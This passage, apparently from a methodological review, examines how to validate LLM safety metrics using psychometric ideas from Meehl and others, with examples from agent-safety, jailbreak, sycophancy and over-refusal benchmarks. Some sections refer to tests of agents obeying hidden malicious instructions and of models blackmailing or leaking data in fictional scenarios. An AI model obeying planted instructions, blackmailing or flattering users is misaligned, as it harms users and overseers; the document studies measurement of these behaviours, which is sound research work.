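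The same problem arises with questions, for example when several concern one passage of text. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns, citing Miller, that ignoring such clusters can make standard errors too small by a factor of three or more. Corrections for clustering are themselves less reliable in small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval on simulated clustered questions, and only those from a Bayesian model that represented the clusters explicitly worked well. With only eight developers as clusters, even a clustered bootstrap gives a rough interval.

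Multilevel models describe the grouping directly. As *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) explains, they combine effects shared by the whole population with random deviations for each group. For the confidence example, a suitable version is:

caving = constant + *b*₁ × (confidence − the model's average confidence) + *b*₂ × the model's average confidence + model effect + question effect + error

Here *b*₁ is the slope within models and *b*₂ is the slope between them. In the invented data, *b*₁ is −1 and *b*₂ is 1.5, whereas an ordinary regression on the nine pooled pairs gives a single slope of 0.25. Splitting confidence into two variables matters because real data are noisier than this example, and a regression with random model effects and only one confidence variable would then usually estimate a blend of *b*₁ and *b*₂.

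Because every model answers every question, neither is nested inside the other, so the equation has separate effects for models and questions. *DEPART* (2026) uses a multilevel model for the same reason, since every model in its panel is tested on every benchmark in every language.

Linguists have long had to deal with cases that aren't independent, because languages come in families. *Computational Typology* (2025) tests whether the way a language attaches affixes to words is related to where it puts words such as "in" and "on". A statistical model that separated variation between families from variation within them fitted the data far better than one that treated every language as independent. It showed a positive correlation across families but left unclear whether one exists within them. Studies of language models will often have the same problem, with enough developers to suggest a correlation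 across them but too few models from each to check for one within them.

### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether one safety benchmark can substitute for another when a developer chooses a model to run as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models from nine developers. R-Judge asks a model to identify unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. The unit was the model, with one run per model on each benchmark, and the correlations are Spearman's.

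In a sample of seven models, those that were better at recognizing harmless records on R-Judge tended to be less safe on AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64), but this apparent trade-off disappeared with 18 models (+0.02). When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation between the same R-Judge score and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell, from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20.

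The evidence for a trade-off disappears in the larger sample, but a trade-off could still exist. Leaving out one developer at a time changes the correlation from +0.02 to values between −0.22 and +0.39. Unreliable questions probably don't explain the weak correlation, because on each of the three benchmarks that most models completed, scores from two halves of the questions correlated at 0.96 or higher after correction for test length.

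The correlation also depended on the scoring rule. R-Judge's official score, F1, does not directly measure how many harmless records a model recognizes. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, and five of the 21 models scored lower than that. MMLU correlated 0.76 with F1 but 0.16 with the recognition of harmless records. A prediction about how R-Judge relates to capability could therefore succeed or fail on the same 20 models, depending on which score the researcher chose.

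The strongest correlation was between AgentHarm and a separate test in which users try to bypass a model's safeguards with "jailbreak" prompts. Across 19 models, safety on the two tests correlated at +0.72 after Wang and colleagues adjusted for MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science (95% interval from resampling developers, 0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure harmful compliance, so the correlation is convergent evidence that they reflect something in common, but not that either measures safety in general.

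Even this correlation is uncertain, partly because two models had no usable AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the correlation would fall to 0.46 and its interval would include zero (−0.22 to 0.90). Both tests also use OpenAI models as graders, so some of the agreement could be method variance. But the correlation was still 0.67 when Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm score with refusal rates judged by a Google model, so shared graders probably do not explain most of it.

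The audit could not settle the other predictions. InjecAgent and AgentDojo should agree, since both test resistance to hidden instructions, but only five models had AgentDojo scores. Performance on ordinary customer-service tasks correlated +0.60 with the knowledge tests. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for knowledge, customer-service performance did not correlate significantly with R-Judge, InjecAgent or AgentHarm. This is weak discriminant evidence, because with 18 models the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.62 or larger. It would probably have missed a correlation of 0.4.

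Wang and colleagues later extended part of the study to 41 models from 12 developers. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios had been −0.44 across 21 models, and was −0.16 across 40. The intervals for both correlations and for the change between them include zero, so the data don't show that newer models are different.

In the extension, among 33 models from the seven developers with at least three models each, the developer accounted for about half of the variation in safety ranks in those scenarios and two-thirds in the jailbreak test, after adjustment for knowledge. Chance would produce about a fifth if developers made no difference, so it would clearly be wrong to treat these models as independent.

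Correlations within developers are much harder to interpret. Knowledge and jailbreak safety correlated +0.67 among Anthropic's five models, +0.64 among OpenAI's eight and +0.80 among Qwen's five, but −0.40 for each of Meta, Google and Mistral, which had four models each. The three negative results are what one might expect from chance, because 18 of the 24 possible orderings of four models give a rank correlation of at least 0.4 in either direction. The differences between developers are therefore weak evidence that capability improves safety at some companies but not at others.

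### Checkpoints of one model

Correlations across checkpoints avoid differences between developers, because every data point comes from the same model. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political persuasion and saved a checkpoint after each pass through the training data, up to 12 per run. They gave the checkpoints harmful requests from three general benchmarks. They used one automatic judge, LlamaGuard-3, to measure how many replies were unsafe, and another, WildGuard, to measure how many of the same replies were refusals. If both judges track the same change in the model, the two rates should move in opposite directions during a run.

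In 22 runs, the unsafe rate and the refusal rate moved in opposite directions almost perfectly, with an average Pearson correlation of −0.99. In eight runs with other mixtures of training data, the correlation was much weaker, averaging −0.29 in five runs and −0.53 in three. The unsafe rate varied by about 11 percentage points over a typical run in the first group, and the refusal rate by 16 to 18. In the other eight runs, both varied by roughly one point or less, which left almost no variation to correlate. The judges and the starting model were the same in both groups, so the weaker correlations do not show that the judges had stopped working.

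The −0.99 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Some negative correlation is almost guaranteed, because the judges scored the same replies and a refusal is rarely unsafe. The correlation also doesn't show whether the refusals were justified, which is a separate dispute about over-refusal. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, and any two scores that drift steadily during a run will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. A stricter test would correlate the changes from one checkpoint to the next, because steady drift adds little to that correlation.

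## What a failed prediction shows about a metric

### Four premises and one failure

Suppose a new test of sycophancy counts how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. A researcher believes that sycophantic models also overpraise people's work, and so predicts that models with high scores on the test will get high overpraise ratings from an LLM judge. The researcher runs both tests on a set of models and finds no correlation. The prediction rested on four premises:

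1. The dropped-answer test (M) reflects sycophancy (C).
2. Sycophancy goes with a tendency to overpraise (D).
3. The judge's ratings (N) reflect overpraise.
4. The auxiliary assumptions hold: both scores are reliable, the models differ enough, there are enough of them, and the unit of analysis is right.

If all four premises are true, M and N should correlate. They don't, so at least one premise is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, Meehl (1978) thought it was worse in psychology than in physics. The theory of how a cyclotron works is mostly the same well-tested physics that the experimenter is studying, whereas a psychologist's instruments need separate evidence that they work. LLM judges need such evidence too, since no theory of sycophancy explains why they should recognize overpraise.

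The fourth premise also covers influences that nobody thought of. Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, imagines a study of whether introverts and extraverts differ in how much they want company under stress. The psychologist tells students, falsely, that they failed an exam, then looks for signs of wanting company in stories the students make up. But good students may be angry at what they take for a clerical error, and weak students may be used to failing. The prediction could therefore fail even if the theory is right.

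A failure is still evidence against the metric. Suppose the researcher initially gives M a 70% chance of being valid, the theory 80%, and the other two premises 90% each, all independent. Suppose also that the prediction never fails when all four are true, and fails equally often whichever of them are false. After the failure, the probability that M is invalid rises from 30% to 55%, and the probability that the theory is wrong rises from 20% to 37%. (The probabilities for the four premises add up to more than 100% because several can be false at once.)

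### Placing the blame

The researcher can narrow down the cause of the failure by checking the premises separately. They can replace N, for example with human ratings of overpraise, or repeat the study with reliable scores and a wide range of models. If the prediction fails again and the researcher is now certain of premises 3 and 4, the probability that M is invalid rises to 68%.

The remaining possibility is that the theory is wrong, which other measures of sycophancy can test. If two other sycophancy tests correlate with overpraise as predicted, the theory looks sound and the problem is probably in M. If all the sycophancy tests correlate with each other but none correlates with overpraise, the theory is probably wrong. If none of the measures correlate, premise 4 is the first thing to check, because there may be almost no variation left to measure, as in some of the Qwen3-8B training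 runs.

For example, 25 models' self-reports on a questionnaire did not match human ratings of the models. Noise could not explain most of the mismatch, and LLM judges gave the human ratings some support. Both methods were supposed to measure the same traits, so the prediction that they would agree did not depend on a separate theory. The questionnaire is therefore the most likely source of the mismatch.

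A good metric can fail a prediction because the sample is too small. Meehl considers a theorist who expects a correlation of at least 0.35 and runs a study with only a 60% chance of detecting it. He compares this to a chemist who tests for acids with papers, 40% of which give the wrong answer. With 25 independent language models, the chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.35 is even lower, about 40%.

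Researchers should also say beforehand what they would give up if a prediction fails. For example, they might promise to withdraw M if its correlation with N is below 0.20 across at least 60 models while two other sycophancy tests correlate with N as predicted. Without such a promise, somebody can always blame the failed prediction on the judge and keep the metric.

Blaming the judge for a failed prediction is sometimes right. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* describes how Meehl combined Karl Popper's emphasis on refutation with an idea from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, so that a theory's track record affects how we should treat its failures. If a theory has already made several surprising predictions that came true, it is reasonable to suspect an auxiliary assumption first, such as the judge's accuracy. Few language model metrics can be defended this way, because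 benchmark makers rarely test such predictions.

An excuse for a failed prediction should imply a new prediction. If the judge was too lenient to distinguish the models, a stricter judge should produce the missing correlation. If it doesn't, the researcher can no longer attribute the failure to the judge's leniency.

### Risky predictions

A successful prediction supports a theory to the extent that it was risky, meaning unlikely to come true if the theory were false. Meehl's 1978 paper illustrates this with a theory of the weather. If the theory predicts rain sometime in April, nobody will be impressed when it does rain. A prediction of more rain in April than in May is hardly better. A correct prediction of rain on exactly seven days might be a lucky coincidence, but if the theory names the seven days and gives roughly the right number of inches for each, people should take it seriously.

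When a risky prediction succeeds, it can support all the premises behind it at once. Meehl theorized that a single dominant gene underlies schizophrenia, in which case about half of patients' parents should carry it. If a psychological test flags 80% of carriers and 10% of other people (invented figures), it should flag 45% of the parents. If it does, the result supports both the theory and the test, because it would be a strange coincidence for errors in the two to cancel out. Meehl admitted that this looks like "heads I win, tails you lose", since he would not necessarily abandon the theory if the figure came out wrong. He thought the asymmetry was reasonable, but only for predictions this precise.

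Meehl criticized reviewers who judge a theory by counting its successes and failures. He argued that a theory with seven significant results in its favour and three against it is not well supported, because the failures weigh more heavily than weak successes.

### The crud factor

In many fields, a positive correlation is unsurprising. Meehl used the term "crud factor" for the tendency of everything in social science to correlate to some extent with everything else. In 1966, he and David Lykken analysed questionnaires from 57,000 high-school seniors in Minnesota, covering family, school, religion, hobbies and plans. They compared 15 variables, and all 105 possible pairs had a statistically significant relationship. When they split the hobbies and school clubs into separate variables, 92% of 990 pairs were significantly related. These relationships were real, and Meehl thought each had some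 complicated cause, but someone could cite many of them as confirmation of a theory chosen at random.

Meehl calculated how often studies would "confirm" worthless theories. Suppose psychologists match each theory with a random pair of variables and guess the direction of their relationship. If the average correlation is 0.30 and each study compares two groups of 37 people, they will "confirm" about one worthless theory in three. This rate is far above the usual 5% significance level because that level is the error rate when the true relationship is exactly zero. Larger samples increase this rate because they make it easier to detect these correlations.

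A similar problem arises when researchers correlate two weakly validated instruments. In Meehl's example, each instrument correlates 0.40 with what it should measure (its validity), and the two correlate 0.40 with each other. Yet if the constructs were their only connection, the correlation between the instruments could be at most 0.40 × 0.40, or 0.16. Most of the observed correlation must come from something else, such as a shared method. Two LLM judges that agree only modestly with people could easily produce the same result.

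### General capability and *Safetywashing*

For language models, general capability has much the same effect as the crud factor. Larger models trained on more data do better on most tests, so two tests can correlate strongly even if they measure no specific construct in common.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them on a common scale. They then found the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. This combination, the first principal component, accounted for about 71% of the variance, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation between capability and each safety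 benchmark, after orienting the safety benchmarks so that a higher score meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, with the answer in the text | Reads the answer correctly | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
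| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
| BBQ, without enough information | Avoids stereotyped guesses | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. A study of 25 independent models would confirm a predicted positive correlation between two benchmarks with that correlation about 99% of the time, whatever the reason for the prediction.

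Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. A developer could raise its TruthfulQA score simply by training a larger model. If a nomological network predicts that honesty has little relation to capability, the correlation of 0.81 between TruthfulQA scores and capability is a failed prediction, and the metric is probably at fault, because avoiding a misconception requires knowing the truth. ETHICS may be a good measure of moral knowledge, but it would be a mistake to use it as a measure of moral behaviour.

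The sycophancy result is harder to interpret. Ren and colleagues group it with benchmarks that have low correlations, because more capable models do not score better on it. But for construct validity the strength of a correlation matters as well as its sign, and −0.67 is as strong as the typical correlation between two capability benchmarks. More capable models may have been more sycophantic, or they may just have been better at working out which answer the user wanted. Even if the 26 models were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.84 to −0.38. The models were from the Llama 3 generation, and developers have since trained models specifically against sycophancy, so the relationship may no longer hold.

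A low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is valid, as Ren and colleagues point out. A test that assigned scores at random would also have a correlation near zero.

Sometimes a metric's scoring formula makes it partly a measure of capability. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. Ren and colleagues show that it is the sum of two parts, one for calibration error and one that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their Brier scores come entirely from the second part, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first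 model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy on MMLU, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

### Separating scale from the construct

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns tries to separate the effect of a model's size from more specific abilities. Kearns compared the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles, and found an average correlation of 0.64 between two tasks. Kearns then predicted each score from the model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), subtracted the prediction and correlated what was left. The average correlation fell to 0.48, so size explained some of the agreement between tasks, but most of it remained.

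The "structured capabilities model" builds size into the explanation. An ordinary factor model explains the 19 scores by a few unobserved capabilities, plus an error for each task. Kearns adds a step in which size influences each capability:

number of parameters → capabilities → task scores

In the ordinary model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mostly a proxy for size.

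The results don't quite establish this, because the structured model also replaced the straight-line relationship between capabilities and scores with an S-shaped curve. When Kearns used the curve but left size out, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. The curve therefore seems to have split up the dominant factor. The structured model also had a lower average error than a rival method when predicting scores on unseen tasks (1.16 against 1.47), but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

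None of the 19 tasks tests safety. The same approach could in principle separate the effect of model size from sycophancy, but many companies do not publish their models' sizes, and two models of the same size can differ greatly in capability.

### Holding capability constant

A simpler tool is partial correlation, which estimates how strongly M and N would correlate among models with the same capability, G:

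partial *r* = (*r*<sub>MN</sub> − *r*<sub>MG</sub> × *r*<sub>NG</sub>) / √[(1 − *r*<sub>MG</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>NG</sub>²)]

Suppose M and N correlate 0.50, but each correlates 0.70 with capability. The partial correlation between M and N, controlling for capability, is (0.50 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.02. Capability therefore explains almost all of the correlation that seemed to confirm the prediction.

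Adjusting for capability can also support a prediction that seemed to fail. If M and N correlate only 0.10, while M correlates 0.60 with capability and N correlates −0.50, the partial correlation between M and N is about 0.58. The unadjusted correlation was low because capability raised one score and lowered the other. Since the adjustment can make a prediction look either better or worse, researchers should decide whether to make it before they see the results.

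The main objection to controlling for capability is that it can remove part of the construct. Suppose more capable models really are more sycophantic because they are better at guessing what users want, and sycophancy correlates 0.80 with capability. Two tests that each correlate 0.90 with sycophancy would then correlate 0.81 with each other and 0.72 with capability. Controlling for capability would reduce the correlation between the tests to 0.61, even though both measure sycophancy well.

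Meehl described the same difficulty in research on children's IQ and their families' socioeconomic status. Status may affect IQ, but it may also reflect abilities that children inherit from their parents. Researchers therefore can't tell from statistics alone whether to adjust for status. They also need some knowledge of what causes what.

The adjustment can also remove too little. If capability is the only thing M and N have in common, and each correlates 0.70 with it, adjusting for a capability score with a reliability of 0.8 still leaves a partial correlation of about 0.16. Researchers should therefore report the correlation with and without the adjustment, and state the causal assumptions that would justify each. Keeping capability out of the score from the start is better still, as the narrow definition of sycophancy given earlier is meant to do.

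### Which predictions risk the most

The table below ranks five kinds of prediction by how likely they are to come true even if the theory is irrelevant. The ranking is based on the illustrative assumptions that true correlations between unrelated tests follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.30, and that every possible ordering is equally likely. Under these assumptions, 91% of unrelated pairs correlate positively, so correctly predicting a positive sign can raise the odds in favour of a theory by only about 10%.

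A prediction of "no relationship" needs a margin around zero, because a correlation of exactly zero is very rare. This is similar to the "good-enough principle" of Serlin and Lapsley, in *Rationality in Psychological Research*. Such predictions are much easier to refute than to confirm. With a margin of 0.10 either side of zero, an observed correlation of 0.50 across 25 models would be enough to refute the prediction, but confirming it would take about 385 independent models, even if the observed correlation were exactly zero.

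The figure for dose-response is the most optimistic, because scores often drift steadily during training for unrelated reasons. A fair test needs a comparison model given the same amount of unrelated training. In every row, a result too imprecise to meet the failure condition does not automatically count as a success.

| Prediction | Example | Chance if the theory is irrelevant | Counts as failure |
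|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | M and N correlate positively | 91% | The 95% interval is entirely below zero |
| Ordering | M correlates most with N, less with P and least with Q | 17% | Any two are clearly in the wrong order |
| Size | M and N correlate between 0.55 and 0.70 | 15% | The interval is entirely outside this range |
| Equivalence to zero | M and capability correlate between −0.10 and 0.10 | 11% | The interval is entirely outside this range |
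| Dose-response | M rises at each of four increases in a kind of training | Under 1% | M falls at any step by more than repeat runs vary, or rises as much in the comparison model |

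## Whether the construct must exist, and whether harms should correlate

When a test of how often a model drops its answers doesn't correlate with a measure of overpraise, researchers ask whether the test or the theory is wrong. The answer depends partly on what a construct is, which psychologists disagree about. Some constructs may also be totals of unrelated parts, in which case the parts don't need to correlate.

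### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl define a construct by its place in a network of laws, so researchers can talk about sycophancy without claiming that anything inside a model corresponds to it. Replacing one of the laws slightly changes what "sycophancy" means.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) rejected this view and proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations can be evidence of validity, but they don't make a test valid. For example, height and weight correlate at about 0.80, but bathroom scales don't measure height. A metre rule still measures length when every rod in a batch is the same length, even though its readings then can't correlate with anything. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how an attribute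 produces the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review, describes a case where a model scored well because of a bias rather than the ability being tested. Strachan and colleagues gave language models a test about social blunders, in which the right answer is that the speaker didn't know the remark would offend. LLaMA2-70B did badly on most related tests but beat both humans and GPT-4 on this one. When the researchers added stories implying that the character did know, the model failed to adjust. It was biased towards attributing ignorance to characters, which happened to give the right answer on the original test.

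The psychologist Samuel Messick set out the third account in 1989, and Michael Kane refined it. In their account, validity is not a property of the test itself but the degree to which evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from its scores and the actions they take. Anthropic's relationship test might justify choosing one Claude model over another for relationship advice, but not the claim that the chosen model will resist pressure in a medical consultation.

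Messick thought evidence about validity also included the social consequences of using a test. Critics think this makes the concept too broad. Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues, in *Rethinking psychological measurement*, prefer a causal definition that covers only measurement.

The three accounts treat the missing correlation with overpraise differently. On the network account, researchers must change either the test or the meaning of "sycophancy". On the causal account, the missing correlation is evidence against the test only if there is good reason to think real sycophancy causes overpraise or shares a cause with it. On Messick and Kane's account, it matters only if the intended use of the test depends on the correlation. For example, a school that uses the test to choose a model as a maths tutor may not care whether the model overpraises poems.

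### Freiesleben's case for networks

Freiesleben argues that the network account suits language models best. The argument is about capabilities such as reasoning, so applying it to sycophancy or harmfulness requires a further inference.

The first premise is that the causal account is too strict. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Interpretability research, which looks for the internal mechanisms behind a model's output, might in principle find such an attribute. But according to Freiesleben, it has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow things, such as the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. Freiesleben thinks it would be too restrictive to conclude that there is nothing to measure, because words for capabilities still help people describe and predict what models do.

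However, researchers can intervene on a model's internals far more easily than on a brain. If they find an internal signal that tracks the user's opinion, they could strengthen or weaken it and check whether the model drops more or fewer correct answers under pressure, while its accuracy without pressure stays the same. This would test the causal claim directly. It wouldn't prove that the signal is sycophancy, since it might be a broader tendency to follow the user's lead. Still, the premise seems weaker for a narrow tendency like dropping correct answers than for reasoning.

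Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane's account offers little help in working out what a construct is. Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a network. This is a good reason to use a network, but not a reason to rely on a network alone. Freiesleben allows that the network account would benefit from Messick and Kane's ideas once attention shifts to the legal or ethical implications of scores. People already care about those implications in safety testing, so the two accounts are better used together.

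The argument also works only if networks are rich enough to give a construct its meaning. Borsboom and colleagues doubted that any network in psychology could do this. For example, if intelligence is whatever is associated with more general knowledge and less crime, years of schooling might fit the description equally well. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks are thin because it's hard to give the same people many tests, whereas researchers can easily give a language model hundreds.

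This reply is only partly convincing, because more links help only if they distinguish between rival constructs. General capability raises most scores, so a hundred more positive correlations might fit almost any ability. The small network that linked sycophancy to preference training and to dropped answers has the same weakness, because a tendency to treat everything the user says as an instruction could explain both links. A better third link would be that sycophancy doesn't make a model more likely to obey formatting requests.

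Finally, Freiesleben recommends starting from networks that psychologists have already tested on people, so that words like "reasoning" keep roughly their ordinary meaning. Freiesleben's example is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in three layers, from narrow tasks through broad abilities such as reasoning to a single general factor. The theory implies that reasoning should correlate with working memory. Some studies suggest that language models can be very good at reasoning and very poor at working memory, and Freiesleben accepts that a network for models may differ from the human one. Sycophancy and harmful compliance also lack an equally established theory to borrow.

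### When human networks don't transfer

Links from human psychology can even reverse in language models. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an experimenter told participants to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. Lin reports that when Zakazov and colleagues (2024) simulated the experiment, models prompted to be highly agreeable disobeyed much earlier than models with no personality prompt, although one might expect agreeable people to obey for longer. Many of the highly agreeable models stopped before the learner showed any distress, at a point where the least agreeable models were still obeying.

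This result doesn't necessarily mean that the measure of obedience is bad. Agreeableness includes both compliance and kindness, and Milgram's experiment sets them against each other. A model that plays an agreeable character may put kindness first. Prompting a model to be agreeable also differs from comparing models that are more or less agreeable without a prompt, so it can't show how agreeableness and obedience would correlate across models. Testing a sycophancy metric by telling a model to "be sycophantic" would have the same problem, since the result would depend on what the model associates with the word.

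Other failures are harder to explain this way. Lin describes models that agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert", and a model that scored low on extraversion in a questionnaire but wrote highly extraverted replies. The groupings of questionnaire items found in people's answers also fit models' answers poorly.

But measures designed for language models have done better. Ma and colleagues (2025) adapted the Implicit Association Test, which infers attitudes from word associations, for models, using 5,000 neutral words. The scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models generated. Both measures concern the emotional tone of words, so a correlation was fairly easy to predict, but results from the human questionnaires often didn't match easy predictions either. Another group analysed the values expressed in models' free text and found largely the same structure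 that psychologists expect in people. The evidence therefore counts more strongly against giving models human questionnaires than against borrowing the constructs behind them.

### One cause or many parts

Psychologists call a construct reflective if it causes the behaviors that a test records. If sycophancy is reflective, one tendency makes a model drop correct answers, overpraise essays and endorse bad plans. These behaviors should correlate because they share a cause. Leaving one out makes the test less reliable but doesn't change what it measures.

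A formative construct is built from its parts. A score for stressful life events, for example, might add up divorce, redundancy and bereavement. Losing a job doesn't cause a relative's death, so there's no reason to expect these events to correlate strongly. Leaving out bereavement would still change what the score means.

The usual checks on a test can therefore be misleading. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of internal consistency for a test with *k* parts, is:

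alpha = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the parts' variances / variance of the total)

If the parts are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of their variances, and alpha is zero. Alpha is zero even if the researcher measures every part perfectly and would get the same total on a repeat measurement. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* recommends other evidence for formative measures, such as whether the parts cover the concept, how they relate to outside variables, and how much the result changes when one part is removed.

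Bollen and Ting (2000), in *A Tetrad Test for Causal Indicators*, proposed a statistical way to tell the two kinds apart. If four measures share one cause and nothing else, their correlations obey:

*r*₁₂ × *r*₃₄ = *r*₁₃ × *r*₂₄ = *r*₁₄ × *r*₂₃

If a single cause accounts for all the correlations among four measures, and it correlates 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 with them, then multiplying the correlation between the first two measures by the correlation between the last two gives (0.8 × 0.7) × (0.6 × 0.5), or 0.168. The other two ways of pairing the measures give the same product because they multiply the same four numbers. The parts of a formative construct don't have to show this equality. But other causal structures can also produce it, so researchers still need a theory of what causes what. Four unrelated measures show it too, because all their products are zero. With only a few dozen models,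 estimates of the products would also be very imprecise.

Some psychologists doubt that adding up parts is measurement at all. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, argues that formative measurement relies on conceptions of constructs, measures and causality that are hard to defend. Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015) agree that not every indicator is reflective, but point out that a list of causes can't by itself identify what they cause. Weapons advice and leaks of private data both contribute to harm, for instance, but also to bad publicity. To tell which of these a total represents, researchers would also need to look at its effects.

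### Harmfulness and bias as totals

A model that gives weapons advice is not necessarily more likely to leak private data. Giving weapons advice usually involves complying with a request the model should have refused, but a model can leak private data after a harmless request if it repeats something from its training data or from a file it was given access to. A score that adds the two harms together may be useful even if it doesn't reflect a single harmful tendency.

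Some harms probably share a cause. A general tendency to refuse could reduce help with weapons, fraud and malware, so scores for those harms should correlate. Wang and colleagues found a correlation between AgentHarm and a jailbreak test, which fits this explanation. Harmfulness may therefore be a total of several parts, some of which are reflective.

Bias could have a similar structure. Models might learn many stereotypes from the same training data, which would make some kinds of bias correlate. But a model that tends to guess that an old man is forgetful won't necessarily give worse answers to people who write in a dialect. In *Safetywashing*, scores on BBQ's test of stereotyped guesses and on Discrim-Eval correlated with capability in opposite directions. With 26 models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, so this is only weak evidence that the two benchmarks measure different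 things.

If leaks and weapons advice turn out to be uncorrelated, this is evidence against the claim that one tendency causes both, but not against the total. On the causal account, the total still wouldn't be a valid measure of a "harmfulness" inside the model, though each part could be a valid measure of something narrower. On Messick and Kane's account, the total could be a valid basis for deciding which model to release.

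A network can make several predictions about a total:

- Suppose a benchmark averages four harms with equal weight. If training reduces weapons advice from 20% to 4% of requests and changes nothing else, the total should fall by four percentage points. A larger drop would mean that other harms had fallen too, which would be some evidence of a shared cause.
- If the four parts are uncorrelated and vary equally, and an outside variable correlates 0.60 with one part and zero with the others, it should correlate 0.60/√4, or 0.30, with the total. A researcher who predicted 0.60 would wrongly conclude that the benchmark had failed.
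- If the weights reflect how much damage each harm does, the total should predict actual damage better than any single part does. This is the most important prediction and the hardest to test, because it requires data on what happens to users and other people.

Correlations between each part and the total aren't evidence of validity, because even four uncorrelated parts with equal variance would each correlate 0.50 with their sum.

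The weights can also decide which model looks safer, as in this invented example:

| | Leaks private data | Gives weapons advice | Average, equal weights | Average, weapons advice counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 2% | 16 | 9 |
| Model B | 10% | 12% | 11 | 11.5 |

Model B looks safer if the two harms have equal weight, but Model A looks safer if weapons advice counts three times as much as the other harm. The right weighting depends on how bad each harm is, which correlations between them don't measure.

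### The ethical question

Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, make a similar complaint about measures of well-being. They think Cronbach and Meehl's approach is sound in theory, but that in practice researchers rely on statistics and avoid asking what well-being is. For example, the evidence reported for the Satisfaction with Life Scale included a single factor that accounted for 66% of the variance in its five items, and a correlation of 0.43 with interview ratings of how active and self-directed 53 elderly people were. These results are reassuring, but many different scales could produce similar ones.

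Almost everything correlates with well-being to some extent, so two different measures can both look valid. In one global survey, people's evaluations of their lives were more closely related to material prosperity, while their reported feelings were more closely related to factors such as being treated with respect and having friends to count on. Some researchers prefer life evaluations because they correlate more strongly with income and governance. Alexandrova and Haybron object that this assumes an answer to what matters in life. If well-being consists of pleasure, it might in fact depend less on income than life evaluations do.

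Their second example is PANAS, a popular 20-item mood questionnaire. Its makers shortened a long list of English mood words using factor analysis, which groups items that vary together. The final list includes "alert" and "attentive" but not joy, sadness or tranquillity. Alexandrova and Haybron accept that the questionnaire may be useful, but see little reason to expect this procedure to pick out the feelings that matter most. They want researchers to also check a measure's "normative validity", meaning whether it respects what is important about the construct.

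One reply is that whether a test measures its construct is separate from whether the construct is worth measuring. PANAS might measure a certain kind of mood very well even if that mood matters little to well-being. This reply works if the researchers claim only to measure that kind of mood, but not if they call the result "well-being", or if a developer calls a score "harmfulness", because those words imply that the measure covers the most important things.

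A more practical reply is that psychologists aren't trained to settle what makes a life go well, and that philosophers disagree about it too. Alexandrova and Haybron acknowledge this and ask only that validation papers discuss the question at least briefly. They add that it should count against a measure if no theory of well-being makes its construct important.

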